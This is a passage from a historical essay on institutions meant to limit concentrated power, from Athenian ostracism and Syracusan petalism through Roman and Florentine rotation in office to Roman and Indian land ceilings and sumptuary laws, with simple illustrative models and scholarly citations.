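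Salamanca objects that politicians would have needed to see the penalty used a few times to learn this lesson, and the Athenians exiled nobody for the first twenty years. A larger problem is that Węcowski treats even the ninety years of disuse after Hyperbolus as a sign that the law was still working. Oligarchs overthrew the democracy twice near the start of that period, and if the deterrent was working then, it is hard to say what would count as failure. Węcowski's reviewer adds that even a correct account of how ostracism worked would not show why Cleisthenes created it.

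The economist George Tridimas looks instead at the voters, noting that different people attended the two votes. Perhaps 3,000 citizens came to a typical Assembly in the fifth century, whereas the vote in the Agora drew a bigger crowd that included more farmers from outside the city. So the citizen whose vote decided the outcome in the Assembly (the "Assembly voter") probably had different views from the citizen whose vote decided it in the Agora (the "Agora voter").

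Tridimas places every type of leader on a line from 0 to 1 and gives each voter an ideal point *v* on the same line. A voter's satisfaction with a leader at *j* is −(*v* − *j*)², so it falls faster and faster as the leader gets further from the voter's ideal. Suppose there are two leaders, at 0.3 and 0.7, and the Agora voter's ideal is 0.55 while the Assembly voter's is 0.45.

The Agora voter is 0.25 away from the leader at 0.3 and 0.15 away from the leader at 0.7, so he expels the leader at 0.3, whom the Assembly voter prefers. An ostracism would leave the Assembly voter with the leader at 0.7 and a satisfaction of −(0.25)², or −0.0625.

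If the Assembly voter votes no, both leaders stay. Tridimas treats them as one blended leader whose position depends on how often each wins in the Assembly. If each wins half the time, that position is 0.5. This is only 0.05 from the voter's ideal and gives him a utility of −0.0025, so he votes against holding an ostracism.

Tridimas puts most weight on the Assembly voter's uncertainty about what the Agora will do. In this example, though, the voter would refuse an ostracism even if he knew that the Agora would expel the leader he likes less. He would be left with the man at 0.3 and a satisfaction of −0.0225, which is worse than keeping both. With these positions, he gains from an ostracism only if his favourite wins fewer than a quarter of the votes in the Assembly and he is confident enough that the Agora will expel the other man. Tridimas recognises in general terms that a voter may refuse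 even without uncertainty. In the fourth century the city paid the first 6,000 citizens who came to the Assembly, which made the two crowds much alike and the result of an ostracism easier to predict. Tridimas suggests that voters then saw no benefit in removing anyone.

The model's result depends on this blend, because two rivals who take turns winning give the voter a comfortable average, and the model leaves out any harm from their quarrel. Yet Ostwald and Andrewes would expect an ostracism when evenly matched leaders are deadlocked. One can repair the model by assuming that the quarrel harms the Assembly voter by some amount *c* for as long as both men stay. If each leader still wins half the time, the voter votes yes when *c* is above 0.02 if he is sure to get his way, above 0.04 if either leader is equally likely to go, and above 0.06 if he expects to lose his favourite.

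With this change, the model is consistent with both the many refusals and the five exiles of the 480s, when the Persian threat made divided leadership more dangerous. But nobody can measure *c* from the ancient evidence, so the model remains a plausible story about self-interest that can't be tested against that evidence. It also reduces the choice to two men, while excavators have found ostraka naming more than 130.

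### Petalism and the loss of talent

The best-known ancient warning that such laws drive able people away comes from Syracuse, in Sicily. Diodorus, a Sicilian historian of the first century BC, tells the story, and Barbato's *Political Conflict in Diodorus Siculus* examines how he tells it. In about 454 BC, Tyndarides gathered many of the poor as a bodyguard and tried to make himself tyrant. The Syracusans put him on trial and condemned him to death. When his supporters came to rescue him, the "most respectable" citizens captured them and killed them along with him.

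Syracuse then adopted petalism to discourage further attempts. Each voter wrote on an olive leaf the name of the citizen he thought most powerful, and the man with the most votes went into exile for five years. As the leading men left, the most respectable of those who remained withdrew from public life, looked after their estates and turned to luxury. Demagogues and malicious prosecutors took over the city's affairs. After more civil conflict, the Syracusans repealed the law.

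The mechanism is believable, and it depends much more on how often a city exiles people than on how long they stay away. Suppose a city has twenty prominent men, all equally likely to be chosen. If it exiles one every year, as Syracuse supposedly did, a man who stays prominent for twenty years has about a 64 per cent chance of being exiled at least once. If it exiles twelve in seventy-one years, roughly the Athenian rate, his chance is about 16 per cent. A sensible man might well stay out of politics at the Syracusan rate but might take the risk at the Athenian one, as ambitious Athenians clearly did.

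Barbato gives good reason not to rely on the story. Diodorus frames political conflicts around the "most respectable" citizens eleven times, in passages that go back to different sources, and he generally uses these citizens to teach a moral. They warn against the tyrant Dionysius while the crowd is taken in by him, and they are innocent victims of the massacre that brings another tyrant, Agathocles, to power. The account of petalism also has gaps. Tyndarides drew his support from the poor, so it is odd that a popular assembly passed a law against men like him. And if the powerful were in exile and the respectable were at home, somebody else must have persuaded the assembly to repeal the law.

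Some historians have concluded from these problems that Syracuse was not a democracy at the time. Barbato instead suspects that Diodorus exaggerated the withdrawal, or even invented it, to supply a moral reason for the law's sudden repeal. He does not doubt that the law existed. It is still reasonable to fear that a city will lose its talent, but the most famous example is weak evidence for that fear.

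### Ostracism under the four tests

The law on ostracism probably stood from Cleisthenes' time to the late fourth century, and the Athenians actually used it for about seventy years.

Ostracism had a mixed effect on behaviour. Ostracised men left the city, and none is known to have returned with an army, as the exiled tyrant Hippias had tried to do with the Persians at Marathon. But the threat of exile didn't make powerful men modest. In 416, at about the time of the last ostracism, Alcibiades entered seven chariots at Olympia. He later boasted of it to the Assembly and said that a man with a high opinion of himself could fairly refuse to be treated as the equal of others.

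Nobody seized sole power in Athens between 510 and 411, and the old cycle of whole factions exiling one another ended, but ostracism was only one of several changes that could explain this. Cleisthenes had also broken up regional followings with new tribes and set up a Council of Five Hundred, and in 487/6, around the time of the first ostracism, the Athenians began to choose their archons by lot. Corinth also had no tyrant in the fifth century, and there is no evidence that it practised ostracism.

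The Victorian historian George Grote, whom *Pruning of the People* quotes, believed that ostracism protected the young democracy until its leaders had acquired a "constitutional morality", a habit of competing within the rules. He thought the mature democracy could do without it. The coup of 411, only about five years after the last ostracism, is hard to reconcile with such a settled habit. But the Athenians restored their democracy in 403 and kept it for some eighty years without ostracizing anyone.

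In one case ostracism left a single leader dominant, which it was supposed to prevent. After Thucydides, son of Melesias, was ostracised in 443, Pericles had no rival. The procedure could remove the less popular of two leaders, but it did nothing to limit the one who stayed. Overall, ostracism probably helped to end mass exile by giving the Athenians a less drastic way to settle the same quarrels, but there is no good evidence that it ever stopped a particular man from becoming tyrant.

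Ostracism led to relatively few years of exile. If fifteen men, the highest plausible number, had each served the full ten years, their exiles would total 150 years, and several men returned early. In 508 Isagoras had driven out seven hundred families at once. Ostracism is harder to defend as just. When some French politicians proposed introducing it in 1802, the political thinker Benjamin Constant was appalled, and in an 1819 lecture he argued that nobody has the right to exile a citizen whom a regular court has not convicted under a law. "All political exile is a political abuse," he wrote. The mild terms of ostracism do not meet this objection. A term limit only takes back an office that the public lent, whereas the Athenians took men who had committed no offence away from their homes, families and work.

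### Why the penalty stayed mild

Several features probably kept ostracism from turning into the old kind of exile. The Athenians removed only one man a year, so he had no band of fellow exiles to lead home. His followers stayed behind with their property and had little reason to risk it for him. *Pruning of the People* quotes a historian who thought that removing the leader was enough, because Athenian political groups rested on personal ties and broke up without him. In his view, the Athenians considered particular leaders more dangerous than their proposals.

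Because the exile had a fixed length and carried no disgrace, an ostracized man could expect to return and resume his career, as Xanthippus did. Salamanca argues that some men even gained in reputation. Much later, the orator Aelius Aristides wrote that it was nobler to go into exile and be recalled than never to go at all. These terms made the loser easier to remove, but they may also have made him more powerful afterwards.

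Tridimas also models why Cleisthenes might have preferred voting to fighting, and the same logic applies to a man facing ostracism. Suppose his estate is worth 100 to him and power would bring him another 50. He has an even chance of winning a fight, the fighting destroys a fifth of everything, and the loser forfeits his estate. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 150, or 60, before he pays any troops. If ten years abroad reduced his estate's value to him by a fifth, he would keep 80 by leaving quietly, so he would do better to go. If the city also confiscated half the estate, he would keep at most 50 and would do better to fight.

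By the same calculation, mild terms stop working when the man is likely enough to win a fight. If his chance of winning is four in five, fighting is worth 96 before expenses, while leaving is worth 80. The Athenians could be lenient because no one they exiled was strong enough to defeat the rest of them. Aristotle applies the same principle to a lawful king's bodyguard, which he says should be stronger than any individual or small group but weaker than the people.

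## Rotation in office in Rome and Florence

Aristotle suggested, as one alternative to ostracism, giving great honours only briefly. The later republics of Rome and Florence took this much further than Athens did. Rome limited its highest office to one year, and Florence limited its own to two months. Both republics ended under a single ruler, but powerful men in Rome broke the limits openly, while one family in Florence ruled while keeping to them.

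### The Roman ladder of offices

Two consuls headed the Roman Republic and commanded its armies. They served for a year, and either could block the other. In an emergency a consul could name a dictator, who outranked everyone but had to step down when he finished his task or after six months, whichever came first.

In *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), the historian Livy has Mamercus Aemilius, dictator in 434 BC, tell the Assembly that liberty is safest when nobody holds great power for long, and that if an office needs wide powers, the city can at least shorten its term. Mamercus then cuts the term of the censors, who kept the citizen rolls, from five years to eighteen months. Livy wrote the speech some four centuries after the event, so it is better evidence of what Romans came to believe than of what Mamercus said.

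A law of 342 BC barred anyone from holding the same office twice within ten years. Ambitious men also came to hold the offices in a regular order: first quaestor, who handled money, then praetor, who ran courts and sometimes armies, and finally consul. In 180 BC the tribune Lucius Villius carried the *lex Villia annalis*, which set a minimum age for each office. Livy does not record the ages, but a remark by Cicero puts the minimum for a consul at 42 or 43, depending on how one counts. Historians usually date the fixed order of offices to this law, but Pina Polo (2025), in *Cursus Honorum*, also presents Hans Beck's opposing view that career paths kept changing and that no law ever made them a system.

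The rules served the leading families as a group. From 197 BC the Romans elected six praetors a year but still only two consuls, so at most one praetor in three could become consul. A man who held a second or third consulship took a place from someone who had not yet been consul. This fits Cicero's explanation that the age laws were introduced when competition grew fiercer, so that men would compete with others of their own age.

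Romans had always made exceptions. Marcus Valerius Corvinus held six consulships over forty-six years. When tribunes objected in 213 BC that Scipio, who later defeated Hannibal, was too young to be aedile (a city magistrate), he replied that he was old enough if the citizens wanted him. Flamininus became consul for 198 BC before he was thirty, having served only as quaestor. Tribunes objected to him too, but the Senate let the voters decide. During Hannibal's invasion the Romans suspended the limits on repeated consulships but restored them before the war ended, and none of these exceptions produced a tyrant.

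### From Marius to Caesar

In about 151 BC the Romans banned second consulships altogether. Less than twenty years later, the voters exempted Scipio Aemilianus, their best general, to win a war in Spain. Politicians also sometimes used violence to defend rotation. In 133 BC a crowd led by senators killed Tiberius Gracchus, the tribune who had revived an old ceiling on holdings of public land, while he was seeking a second year in office.

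In 105 BC two migrating peoples, the Cimbri and the Teutones, destroyed a large Roman army in southern Gaul. The voters elected Gaius Marius, who had been consul in 107, as consul for 104 while he was still in Africa, and re-elected him for each of the next four years. At ten-year intervals, those five consulships would have taken forty years. Marius had defeated the invaders by 101, so the emergency no longer justified his consulship of 100. He had also enlisted men without property, who looked to their general for land.

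Sulla, consul in 88 BC, received command of a profitable war against Mithridates, a king in Asia Minor. A tribune then persuaded the voters to transfer the command to Marius. Sulla appealed to his soldiers, and although all but one of his senior officers deserted him, the men marched on Rome and took it. After he left for the east, his opponents recaptured the city. Marius began a seventh consulship in 86 and died within weeks. His ally Cinna was consul four years running.

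Sulla won the civil war that followed his return and became dictator in 82 BC, the first in 120 years. His dictatorship had no six-month limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone might kill, then restored the limits on other officeholders by re-enacting the order of offices, the minimum ages and the ten-year gap. He also disqualified tribunes from higher office. When one of his own commanders, Lucretius Ofella, stood for consul without having held the lower offices, Sulla had him killed in the Forum. Sulla himself was consul again in 80, only eight years after his first term. He then gave up power and retired.

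Only a decade later, in 70 BC, Pompey became consul at 35 without having held any of the lower offices. He had won wars for Sulla and then for the Senate, his army was waiting near Rome, and the Senate exempted him from the law. In 67 the voters gave him a three-year command against pirates that covered the whole Mediterranean, and in 66 they added the war against Mithridates. He came home in 62 and disbanded his troops. His second consulship, in 55, complied with the ten-year rule, but it led to a five-year command in Spain, which he exercised through deputies while he stayed near Rome. In 52, after riots had prevented elections, the Senate backed him as sole consul, which broke both the ten-year rule and the rule that there be two consuls.

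Julius Caesar was consul in 59 BC and then governed Gaul for nearly nine years, under a five-year command that the voters renewed. He planned to be consul again in 48, which would have satisfied the ten-year rule. But he wanted to stand for election without coming home, because he would lose his army and his immunity from prosecution if he gave up his command first. His enemies in the Senate refused, and in January 49 he invaded Italy.

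Julius Caesar first became dictator in 49 BC, for eleven days, to hold elections. In 48 he became dictator for a year, in 46 for ten years, and in February 44 in perpetuity. A group of senators stabbed him to death a month later. The assassination did not restore the Republic, and in 43 Caesar's heir Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, marched on Rome and became consul at nineteen.

### What went wrong in Rome

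Both the voters and the Senate made exceptions to the limits on office when they were frightened or when a general was already outside the city. The voters gave Marius his consulships and Pompey his war against the pirates, while the Senate exempted Pompey in 70 and backed him as sole consul in 52. Eighteenth-century writers often blamed the voters for the Republic's fall. Thomas Chapman, whose 1750 tract Pina Polo's volume discusses, thought the Republic might have survived if the Senate had held the power to make laws, but the Senate's part in these exemptions does not support his view.

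Rome had made exceptions for more than two centuries without losing control of its generals, so exceptions alone do not explain the collapse either. The length of commands had changed much more. Early consuls led citizen farmers for a season and went home, but from 326 BC the Romans could extend a general's command after his year as consul had ended. The nineteenth-century scholar Wilhelm Becker saw this extension and the age laws as two halves of a compromise, which kept a few men from monopolising office while letting the state keep experienced generals. But the compromise meant that a consul could keep his command, which was more dangerous than the office itself, after his term ended.

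The historian P. A. Brunt emphasised the soldiers, most of them poor countrymen who wanted land. The Senate would not provide it, so they depended on generals who might. Sulla's march fits this account better than Pompey's return in 62, when he sent his men home before he had obtained any land for them. A coup required a willing general as well as soldiers who would follow him. Erich Gruen went further and argued that Roman institutions were working reasonably well until 49, and that the civil war caused the Republic's fall rather than being a symptom of its decay.

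Gruen argues persuasively that the civil war was not inevitable in January 49 BC, when many senators still wanted both Caesar and Pompey to disarm. But the dispute could turn into a war only because each man had legions under a command of five years or more. Rome limited how long a man could command an army much less strictly than how long he could be consul.

### Florence draws lots

Florence in the fourteenth century was a republic of merchants and craftsmen. Its executive, the Signoria, consisted of eight priors and a presiding officer called the standard-bearer of justice, all of whom served two months. Two advisory colleges had to be consulted on legislation, one with twelve members who served three months and one with sixteen who served four. Together these bodies had 150 places to fill every year.

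*Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes how Florentines filled public offices by a mixture of voting and lottery. About every five years, neighbourhoods and guilds put forward names, and a commission voted on each man's fitness for office. Officials wrote the approved names on slips and put them into separate bags for each office, district and group of guilds. When a term was about to end, a notary drew slips until he had enough eligible men.

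Many of the men whose names the notary drew were not eligible. According to Belloc and colleagues, a man who had just served could not return to the same office for twelve months or enter either of the other two bodies for four months, and his relatives had to wait eight months. Tax debtors were excluded, as was anyone under 30, or under 40 for standard-bearer. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* adds that the bags stayed locked in the church of Santa Croce between draws. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows surviving bags from 1431 with slips still rolled and tied. One slip names Zanobi Strozzi, who was nineteen at the time. The notary did not draw his name for high office until 1472.

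The system spread office widely among those who qualified. Belloc and colleagues count 10,375 terms of office between 1393 and 1479. Those who served averaged about three terms each, and nobody served more than eighteen. But nobles and labourers outside the guilds could not take part, and the men at the centre could improve their chances of selection. From about 1387 officials drew some of the priors from a small, special bag containing the names of citizens whom the government trusted. In the 1420s friends told the chronicler Giovanni Cavalcanti that "many were elected to office but few to the government", a remark that Witt (1976), in *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407*, says most modern historians accept as accurate. Informal rule existed in Florence before the Medici, who became much better at it.

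### How the Medici ruled without office

Wars in the 1420s emptied Florence's treasury, and the city turned to its rich for loans. Cosimo de' Medici, head of an international bank, became its main lender. Belloc, Galbiati and Drago (2024) report in *The Medici's Quiet Coup* that his network supplied about half of all voluntary credit between 1427 and 1432. Connections also helped the Medici gain power. Padgett and Ansell argue in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* that Florence's elite had split into groups with few ties to one another, and that only the Medici had connections to them all.

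In September 1433 a rival faction led by Rinaldo degli Albizzi had Cosimo arrested and banished on the charge that he had tried to manipulate the selection of officials. The exile lasted a year, because in August 1434 the draw produced a Signoria that favoured him. The Signoria called an assembly of citizens in the main square (a *parlamento*), which approved an emergency commission with power to change the rules (a *balìa*). The commission met on 28 September, recalled Cosimo the next day and then exiled Rinaldo.

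The lottery left any ruling party exposed. If its supporters made up two thirds of the names in the bags, and the nine names were drawn independently, the party would lose its majority in the Signoria about one time in seven. With a new Signoria drawn six times a year, it would have roughly a 61 per cent chance of losing the majority at least once within twelve months. The Signoria that rescued Cosimo was the sixth since the one that had banished him.

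Cosimo's party set out to remove that risk. The commission ordered a new vote on who was fit for office and new bags of names. The important men were now the *accoppiatori*, the officials who prepared the bags. They ordinarily put in the name of every man who had passed the vote, but under the Medici they put in only a few reliable men for each place in the Signoria. The notary still drew the slips, the priors still left after two months, and their relatives still waited their turn. But the government repeatedly extended the accoppiatori's powers, so a small committee whose members rarely changed was choosing each new Signoria.

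Many Florentines disliked the arrangement, and they undid it twice. The city went back to full bags in 1455, and the regime needed another parlamento in 1458, with soldiers around the square, to regain control. In 1465, the year after Cosimo died, the councils restored the full lottery again. Some of the family's leading allies turned against his son Piero, and a parlamento in 1466 brought back the hand-picked bags. These reversals are the best evidence that the bags mattered, since the Medici would hardly have risked a confrontation over a formality. *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) likewise attributes their long dominance to emergency commissions and control of the electoral lists.

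Cosimo was standard-bearer three times, for a total of six months in thirty years. His grandson Lorenzo, who led the regime from 1469 to 1492, never held the post.

Using records of the draws, Belloc and colleagues find that office was not much more concentrated after the Medici took over than before. More than a hundred families entered government for the first time. But a man's surname and his family's faction now predicted far better whether he would serve. Someone who only counted officeholders would have concluded that rotation was working.

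Office also became more profitable, though this is harder to prove. Before the Medici, an extra term was associated with a rise of about one percentile in a man's wealth rank, but that link disappears when Belloc and colleagues use only the differences in office-holding that came from luck in the draw. The rise was 2.85 percentiles for terms served between 1427 and 1456, and 4.54 for those served between 1457 and 1479. By then the draw was no longer random, so they cannot use the same check to show that office caused the gain. The first period also includes the seven years before Cosimo's return. More direct evidence is that the republic began to pay members of the Medici faction higher interest on their loans than it paid other lenders.

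### Citizens or masters

Nicolai Rubinstein's *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966), the standard account, stresses that the Medici depended heavily on legal forms, which set them well apart from the lords of Milan or Mantua. Philip Jones had argued a year earlier that the difference hardly mattered, because republican institutions in Italy often survived in name only. Baker, reviewing the essay collection *The Medici*, finds historians still divided, with eight of its 22 contributors calling the family's position ambiguous. Both views have merit. The Medici had to keep hundreds of citizens content with a share of office and, unlike a duke of Milan, could lose control of the councils. But rotation had failed to limit the leading man, since Cosimo's influence did not depend on any office that could expire.

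Marius's repeated consulships openly broke Roman law, and his opponents could cite that law. The Medici kept Florence's two-month terms and waiting periods but controlled which names went into the bags from which officials were drawn. Neither rule covered that step, so Florentines had no broken law to cite. Modern presidents who hand the office to a loyal successor exploit the same weakness. The contrast between Rome and Florence is not perfect, because the Medici needed emergency commissions to gain control of the bags. Augustus, too, gave up the consulship in 23 BC after several consecutive terms and ruled through other powers while new consuls took office each year.

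After the Florentines expelled the Medici in 1494, they set up a Great Council of more than 3,000 citizens and had it fill offices through electors who could not hold office themselves. But they found that a government which changed every two months was unstable, and in 1502 they made Piero Soderini standard-bearer for life. Ten years later a Spanish army forced him out and the Medici returned. In 1532 twelve reformers from the family's party abolished the Signoria and recognised Alessandro de' Medici as duke.

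## Land ceilings and sumptuary laws

Rotation in office did not restrain the Medici, because their power came from a bank and a network of clients. Some societies have tried to limit wealth more directly, either by capping the land one person may hold or by restricting how the rich may display their wealth, and the Romans tried both.

### Five hundred iugera

As the Romans conquered Italy, they took land from the peoples they defeated. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, written in the second century AD, they let anyone farm the parts left deserted by war in return for a tenth of the grain and a fifth of the fruit. The rich took over most of this public land, bought or seized the small farms next to it, and used slaves to farm all of it. A law traditionally dated to 367 BC therefore barred anyone from holding more than 500 iugera (about 125 hectares) of public land or grazing more than 100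 cattle or 500 sheep on it. Landholders swore to obey the law.

Tradition credits the law to the tribune Gaius Licinius Stolo. Livy reports that a prosecutor later charged Stolo with breaking it, because he and his son together occupied 1,000 iugera. Stolo had emancipated his son, releasing him from a father's legal authority, so each counted as a separate holder with exactly the legal limit. The court rejected this arrangement and fined Stolo 10,000 asses (bronze coins).

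According to Appian, the few Romans who pretended to respect the law made sham transfers of land to their relatives, and the rest ignored it. Plutarch (1921) adds in *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus* that rich men took over their poorer neighbours' leases through "fictitious personages", an early use of nominees, and later held most of the land openly in their own names. Both writers probably exaggerate, because they drew on sources friendly to Tiberius Gracchus, who needed to show that the old law was being broken to justify his own. Livy mentions that in 298 BC magistrates prosecuted many people for holding too much land, and that hardly any were acquitted.

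Historians have doubted the law's date since the nineteenth century, mainly because 500 iugera seems too much for so small a state. Roselaar (2009) reviews the arguments in *Public land in the Roman Republic*. After Rome conquered neighbouring Veii in 396, it had about 700,000 usable iugera, much of it private. Each person's permitted animals would have needed about 1,800 iugera of pasture. If 300 senators had each held this pasture as well as the full 500 iugera, they would have filled 690,000 iugera, nearly the entire territory. But a ceiling does not have to leave room for everyone to reach it, so this shows only that few men can have come near the limit. That would be odd, though not impossible, for a law against an existing abuse.

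Many scholars date the 500-iugera land limit to shortly before 167 BC, when Cato the Elder mentioned it in a speech. He was defending the people of Rhodes, who had wanted Rome to lose a war but had not fought against it, and he asked whether any law fined a man merely for wanting more than 500 iugera. *Una legge immaginaria* (2016) argues that Cato was imitating the language of laws, not citing a real one. Roselaar objects to a second-century date because Livy usually reports controversial land laws but mentions none in those years.

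She accepts the date of 367 and suggests that the limit originally covered private and public land together. A man who owned 300 iugera could then occupy only 200 iugera of public land, and the state could enforce the limit by taking back public land without touching anyone's private farm. She thinks the rule on animals came later, when Rome had more pasture. No ancient source describes the law this way, but her reading removes the main difficulty. If the law was passed after 367, the story of Stolo's fine must be an invention, though it would still show that Romans were familiar with this way of evading the limit.

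### Tiberius Gracchus enforces the limit

As tribune in 133 BC, Tiberius Gracchus proposed that each holder could keep 500 iugera of public land with secure title, and each of his sons another 250. Three commissioners would divide the rest among the poor, who could not sell their plots back to the rich. A man with two sons could now lawfully keep 1,000 iugera, the amount for which Stolo had been fined when he evaded the earlier limit. The commission alarmed landowners because it would take their surplus land, whereas earlier penalties had left them in possession of it.

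The landowners complained that they had bought some of the land from neighbours, buried their ancestors in it, spent their wives' dowries on it and borrowed against it. The poor answered that they had fought the wars that won the land. Both sides had a case. When officials leave a ceiling unenforced for generations, honest buyers pay for land the sellers had no right to keep, and the buyers bear the loss when officials finally enforce it.

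Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill on the landowners' behalf. Gracchus had the voters remove Octavius from office, which was unconstitutional, and the bill passed. The first commissioners were Gracchus, his brother and his father-in-law. Appian explains that the people feared the law would fail unless the whole family took charge of it, but the arrangement also gave one family power over a great deal of other people's property.

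The commission survived Gracchus's murder later that year, but poor land records hampered it more than its opponents did. In Appian's account, landholders refused to list their land, so the commissioners invited informers to testify, and lawsuits multiplied. Many owners had lost their deeds. Nobody had measured the land carefully when Rome first took it, and farmers had since ploughed across the boundaries between their own fields and the state's. After the new survey, some people had to exchange orchards and farm buildings for bare ground or swamp.

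Rome's Italian allies, who farmed much of the public land, asked the general Scipio Aemilianus for help. In 129 BC he persuaded the Senate to give the land disputes to a consul, Tuditanus. Tuditanus saw how hard the work was and left for a war in Illyria. Without a judge, the land commission had little to do.

Appian's story of confusion and delay is incomplete. Scholars estimate that the commission distributed more than 3,000 square kilometres, based on the locations of surviving boundary stones that bear the commissioners' names, mostly in southern Italy. It is less clear whether large estates had caused the poverty that Gracchus wanted to cure. Roselaar suggests that population growth, which divided farms among more heirs, may have mattered as much as the greed of the rich. She also points out that the reform began to turn public land into private property, for the old holders as well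 as the new settlers. Within a century, the state had no arable land left for the limit to apply to.

### India's land ceilings

At independence in 1947, zamindars controlled almost half of India's land. These landlords collected dues from peasants and paid a tax to the state. India was fairly successful in abolishing their position, but much less so in limiting how much land anyone could own. Ghatak and Roy (2007), in *Land reform and agricultural productivity in India*, explain that the constitution left land reform to the states, so the laws and their enforcement varied widely.

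Ashokvardhan (2005), in *Ceiling Laws in India*, a handbook for trainee civil servants, lists the flaws in the laws of 1955 to 1971. The ceilings were high and applied to individuals rather than families. There were many exemptions, and owners could sometimes qualify for one by having their land reclassified. Most laws also failed to cancel transfers that owners had made before the law took effect. Politicians debated the ceilings for years, which gave landowners time to divide their estates and register the pieces in nominees' names, a practice known as *benami*.

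Punjab had trouble finding out who owned what because very few owners and tenants declared their holdings as the state required, even after it extended the deadline to October 1956. Some landlords also evaded the rules that protected tenants from eviction. A landlord would sell the land to his tenant, and an accomplice with a legal right of first purchase would then take it over. The tenant lost his tenancy, and the state had to amend the law in 1959 to give these tenants their farms back.

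In July 1972 the chief ministers of the states agreed on stricter national guidelines:

| Type of land | Ceiling for a family of five |
|---|---|
| Assured irrigation, two crops a year | 10 to 18 acres |
| Assured irrigation, one crop a year | 27 acres |
| Other land | 54 acres |

A family now meant husband, wife and minor children, and larger families could hold up to twice the ceiling. The new laws were to apply retroactively from 24 January 1971 or earlier, and anyone who had transferred land after that date had to prove the transfer was genuine. Compensation was to be well below the market price. But tea, coffee, rubber, cardamom and cocoa plantations stayed exempt, and states could also exempt existing religious, charitable and educational trusts.

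The guidelines also treated every adult son as a separate unit, so a landowner with three adult sons could legally keep four ceilings, or 72 acres of the best land. A dishonest owner could keep more by registering land under other people's names. If each person could hold 54 acres, he would need only ten names to keep an estate of 500 acres. An owner can evade a ceiling on divisible property if he trusts enough people to hold parts of it for him, and a powerful man usually has many relatives and dependants. Modern proposals to cap total wealth face the same difficulty, since company shares are easier to divide than land.

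Dividing an estate among sons can either fulfil the purpose of a land ceiling or evade it. If the sons run their own farms and keep the income, the large estate has broken up, which was the purpose of the law. If the father still makes the decisions and collects the rent, only the names in the land register have changed. Official statistics don't distinguish between the two cases.

### How much land changed hands

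Ghatak and Roy cite an estimate that the states declared only 1.7 per cent of India's cultivated area surplus and distributed about 1 per cent. Most of the distribution had happened by 1986, when a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1986), the upper house of parliament, that the states had declared 7.45 million acres surplus and distributed 58.2 per cent of it, or about 4.3 million acres. The Ministry of Rural Development's *Ceiling on Land Holdings* (2010) puts the amount distributed by the end of 2009 at 5 million acres. The total was still about 5 million in December 2015, with an average of 0.88 acres per recipient, according to Rediff (2016), an Indian news site. By then the total declared surplus had shrunk to 6.7 million acres.

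These figures leave out land that owners genuinely sold, or never bought, because they expected a ceiling. As Ghatak and Roy point out, this makes the area that a reform directly takes a poor measure of its effect. Still, there is little sign that the ceilings had a large effect that the figures miss. A government task force concluded in 1973 that land reform had failed to change the structure of Indian farming. It blamed state governments, over which landowners had considerable influence, for lacking the political will.

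West Bengal did much better. It has about 3 per cent of India's land but accounts for about a fifth of the surplus land that the states distributed. The Hans India (2016), a newspaper, reported that the state had declared 1.41 million acres surplus, taken possession of 93.6 per cent of that land, and distributed about four fifths of what it took. The law was part of the reason. According to a minister's answer to the Parliament of India (1970), West Bengal would disregard any transfer made after 7 August 1969 and replace its blanket exemption for orchards with an allowance of at most two hectares. A court judgment on the law portal TaxTMI (1980) shows that the state also counted a family's land together.

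After 1972 the national guidelines recommended much the same rules to every state, so the wording of the law can't explain the whole difference between them. Left-wing governments in West Bengal wanted the land ceiling enforced and depended less on large landowners for political support.

Kerala, also under left-wing governments, is the other state known for successful land reform, mainly because of how it treated tenants. By 2000 it accounted for almost 23 per cent of Indian tenants who had gained ownership or protected rights. Enforcement of its land ceiling started slowly. A minister told the Parliament of India (1973) that Kerala had ordered owners to surrender 10,407 acres under the law of 1970 and had distributed 1,192 of them. Tenants are easy to identify and have good reason to claim the fields they work, whereas officials looking for surplus land have to discover who really owns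 each plot.

The ceilings also seem to have lowered productivity. Ghatak and Roy found that land reform laws were associated with lower productivity across India, and that ceiling laws accounted for most of the effect. In West Bengal the negative relationship disappeared. The overall finding is unexpected because small farms in poor countries tend to produce more per acre than large ones, so breaking up large farms should raise output. Small farms probably produce more because families work harder on their own land than hired labourers do on someone else's.

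Their comparison follows the same states over time, which removes fixed differences between them, but states that passed more ceiling laws may have changed other policies at the same time. If the effect is real, it may be because the plots were too small and too poor. A foreword to Ashokvardhan's handbook calls the quality of the distributed land "abysmally low" and says new owners received little money to start farming it.

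### Laws against display

In 215 BC, the year after Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, the Romans passed the *lex Oppia*. It barred women from having more than half an ounce of gold, wearing clothes with purple in them, or riding in a carriage in the city except for religious ceremonies. In 195, with the war over, women crowded the streets to demand its repeal, and they won. Cato opposed them, and in the speech Livy gives him, he mentions the 500-iugera limit as another law that greed had made necessary. Roselaar doubts that the real Cato said so.

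The Romans soon began to regulate banquets instead, with laws in 182, 161 and 143 BC that limited the number of guests, among other things. Roselaar says the laws were meant to restrain competition within the elite. A rich man's dinner guests might also be his political supporters, so the limit on guests came closer to limiting power than a rule about wearing purple did, though magistrates rarely enforced it.

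Genoa passed the earliest known sumptuary law in medieval Europe in 1157, and other Italian cities passed hundreds more. Desierto and Koyama describe how these laws were enforced. Fines were the usual penalty. Florence fined the tailor more heavily than the owner of the dress, which was sensible because a city has far fewer tailors than customers. Milan imprisoned tailors who sold forbidden goods, and Venice imprisoned shoemakers whose platforms were too high. Families planning a wedding or baptism had to submit a guest list in advance. In France, informers received part of the fine.

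English parliaments began passing acts about dress in 1337 and repealed them in 1604. Under Elizabeth I, the authorities in London appointed substantial citizens in each ward to look for offenders, and soon had to appoint more. Officials stripped one servant in public for wearing hose of the wrong colour. A lawyer lost his office for appearing before the Privy Council in 1591 or 1592 in great ruffs and other clothes reserved for nobles.

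Sumptuary laws were enforced, though unevenly. In Wildberg, a community of about 1,300 people in the German duchy of Württemberg, officials fined 110 inhabitants in a single year, 1713–14. Most had worn small forbidden items or calico, a cheap cotton cloth. In England, a historian who read 160 wills of late medieval artisans found only one possible violation, a silk girdle, but people may have left illegal clothes out of their wills, and few artisans could afford silk. This evidence mostly shows that the laws could reach villagers and craftsmen, who didn't threaten anybody's power.

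### Redesigned clothes and fines as a price

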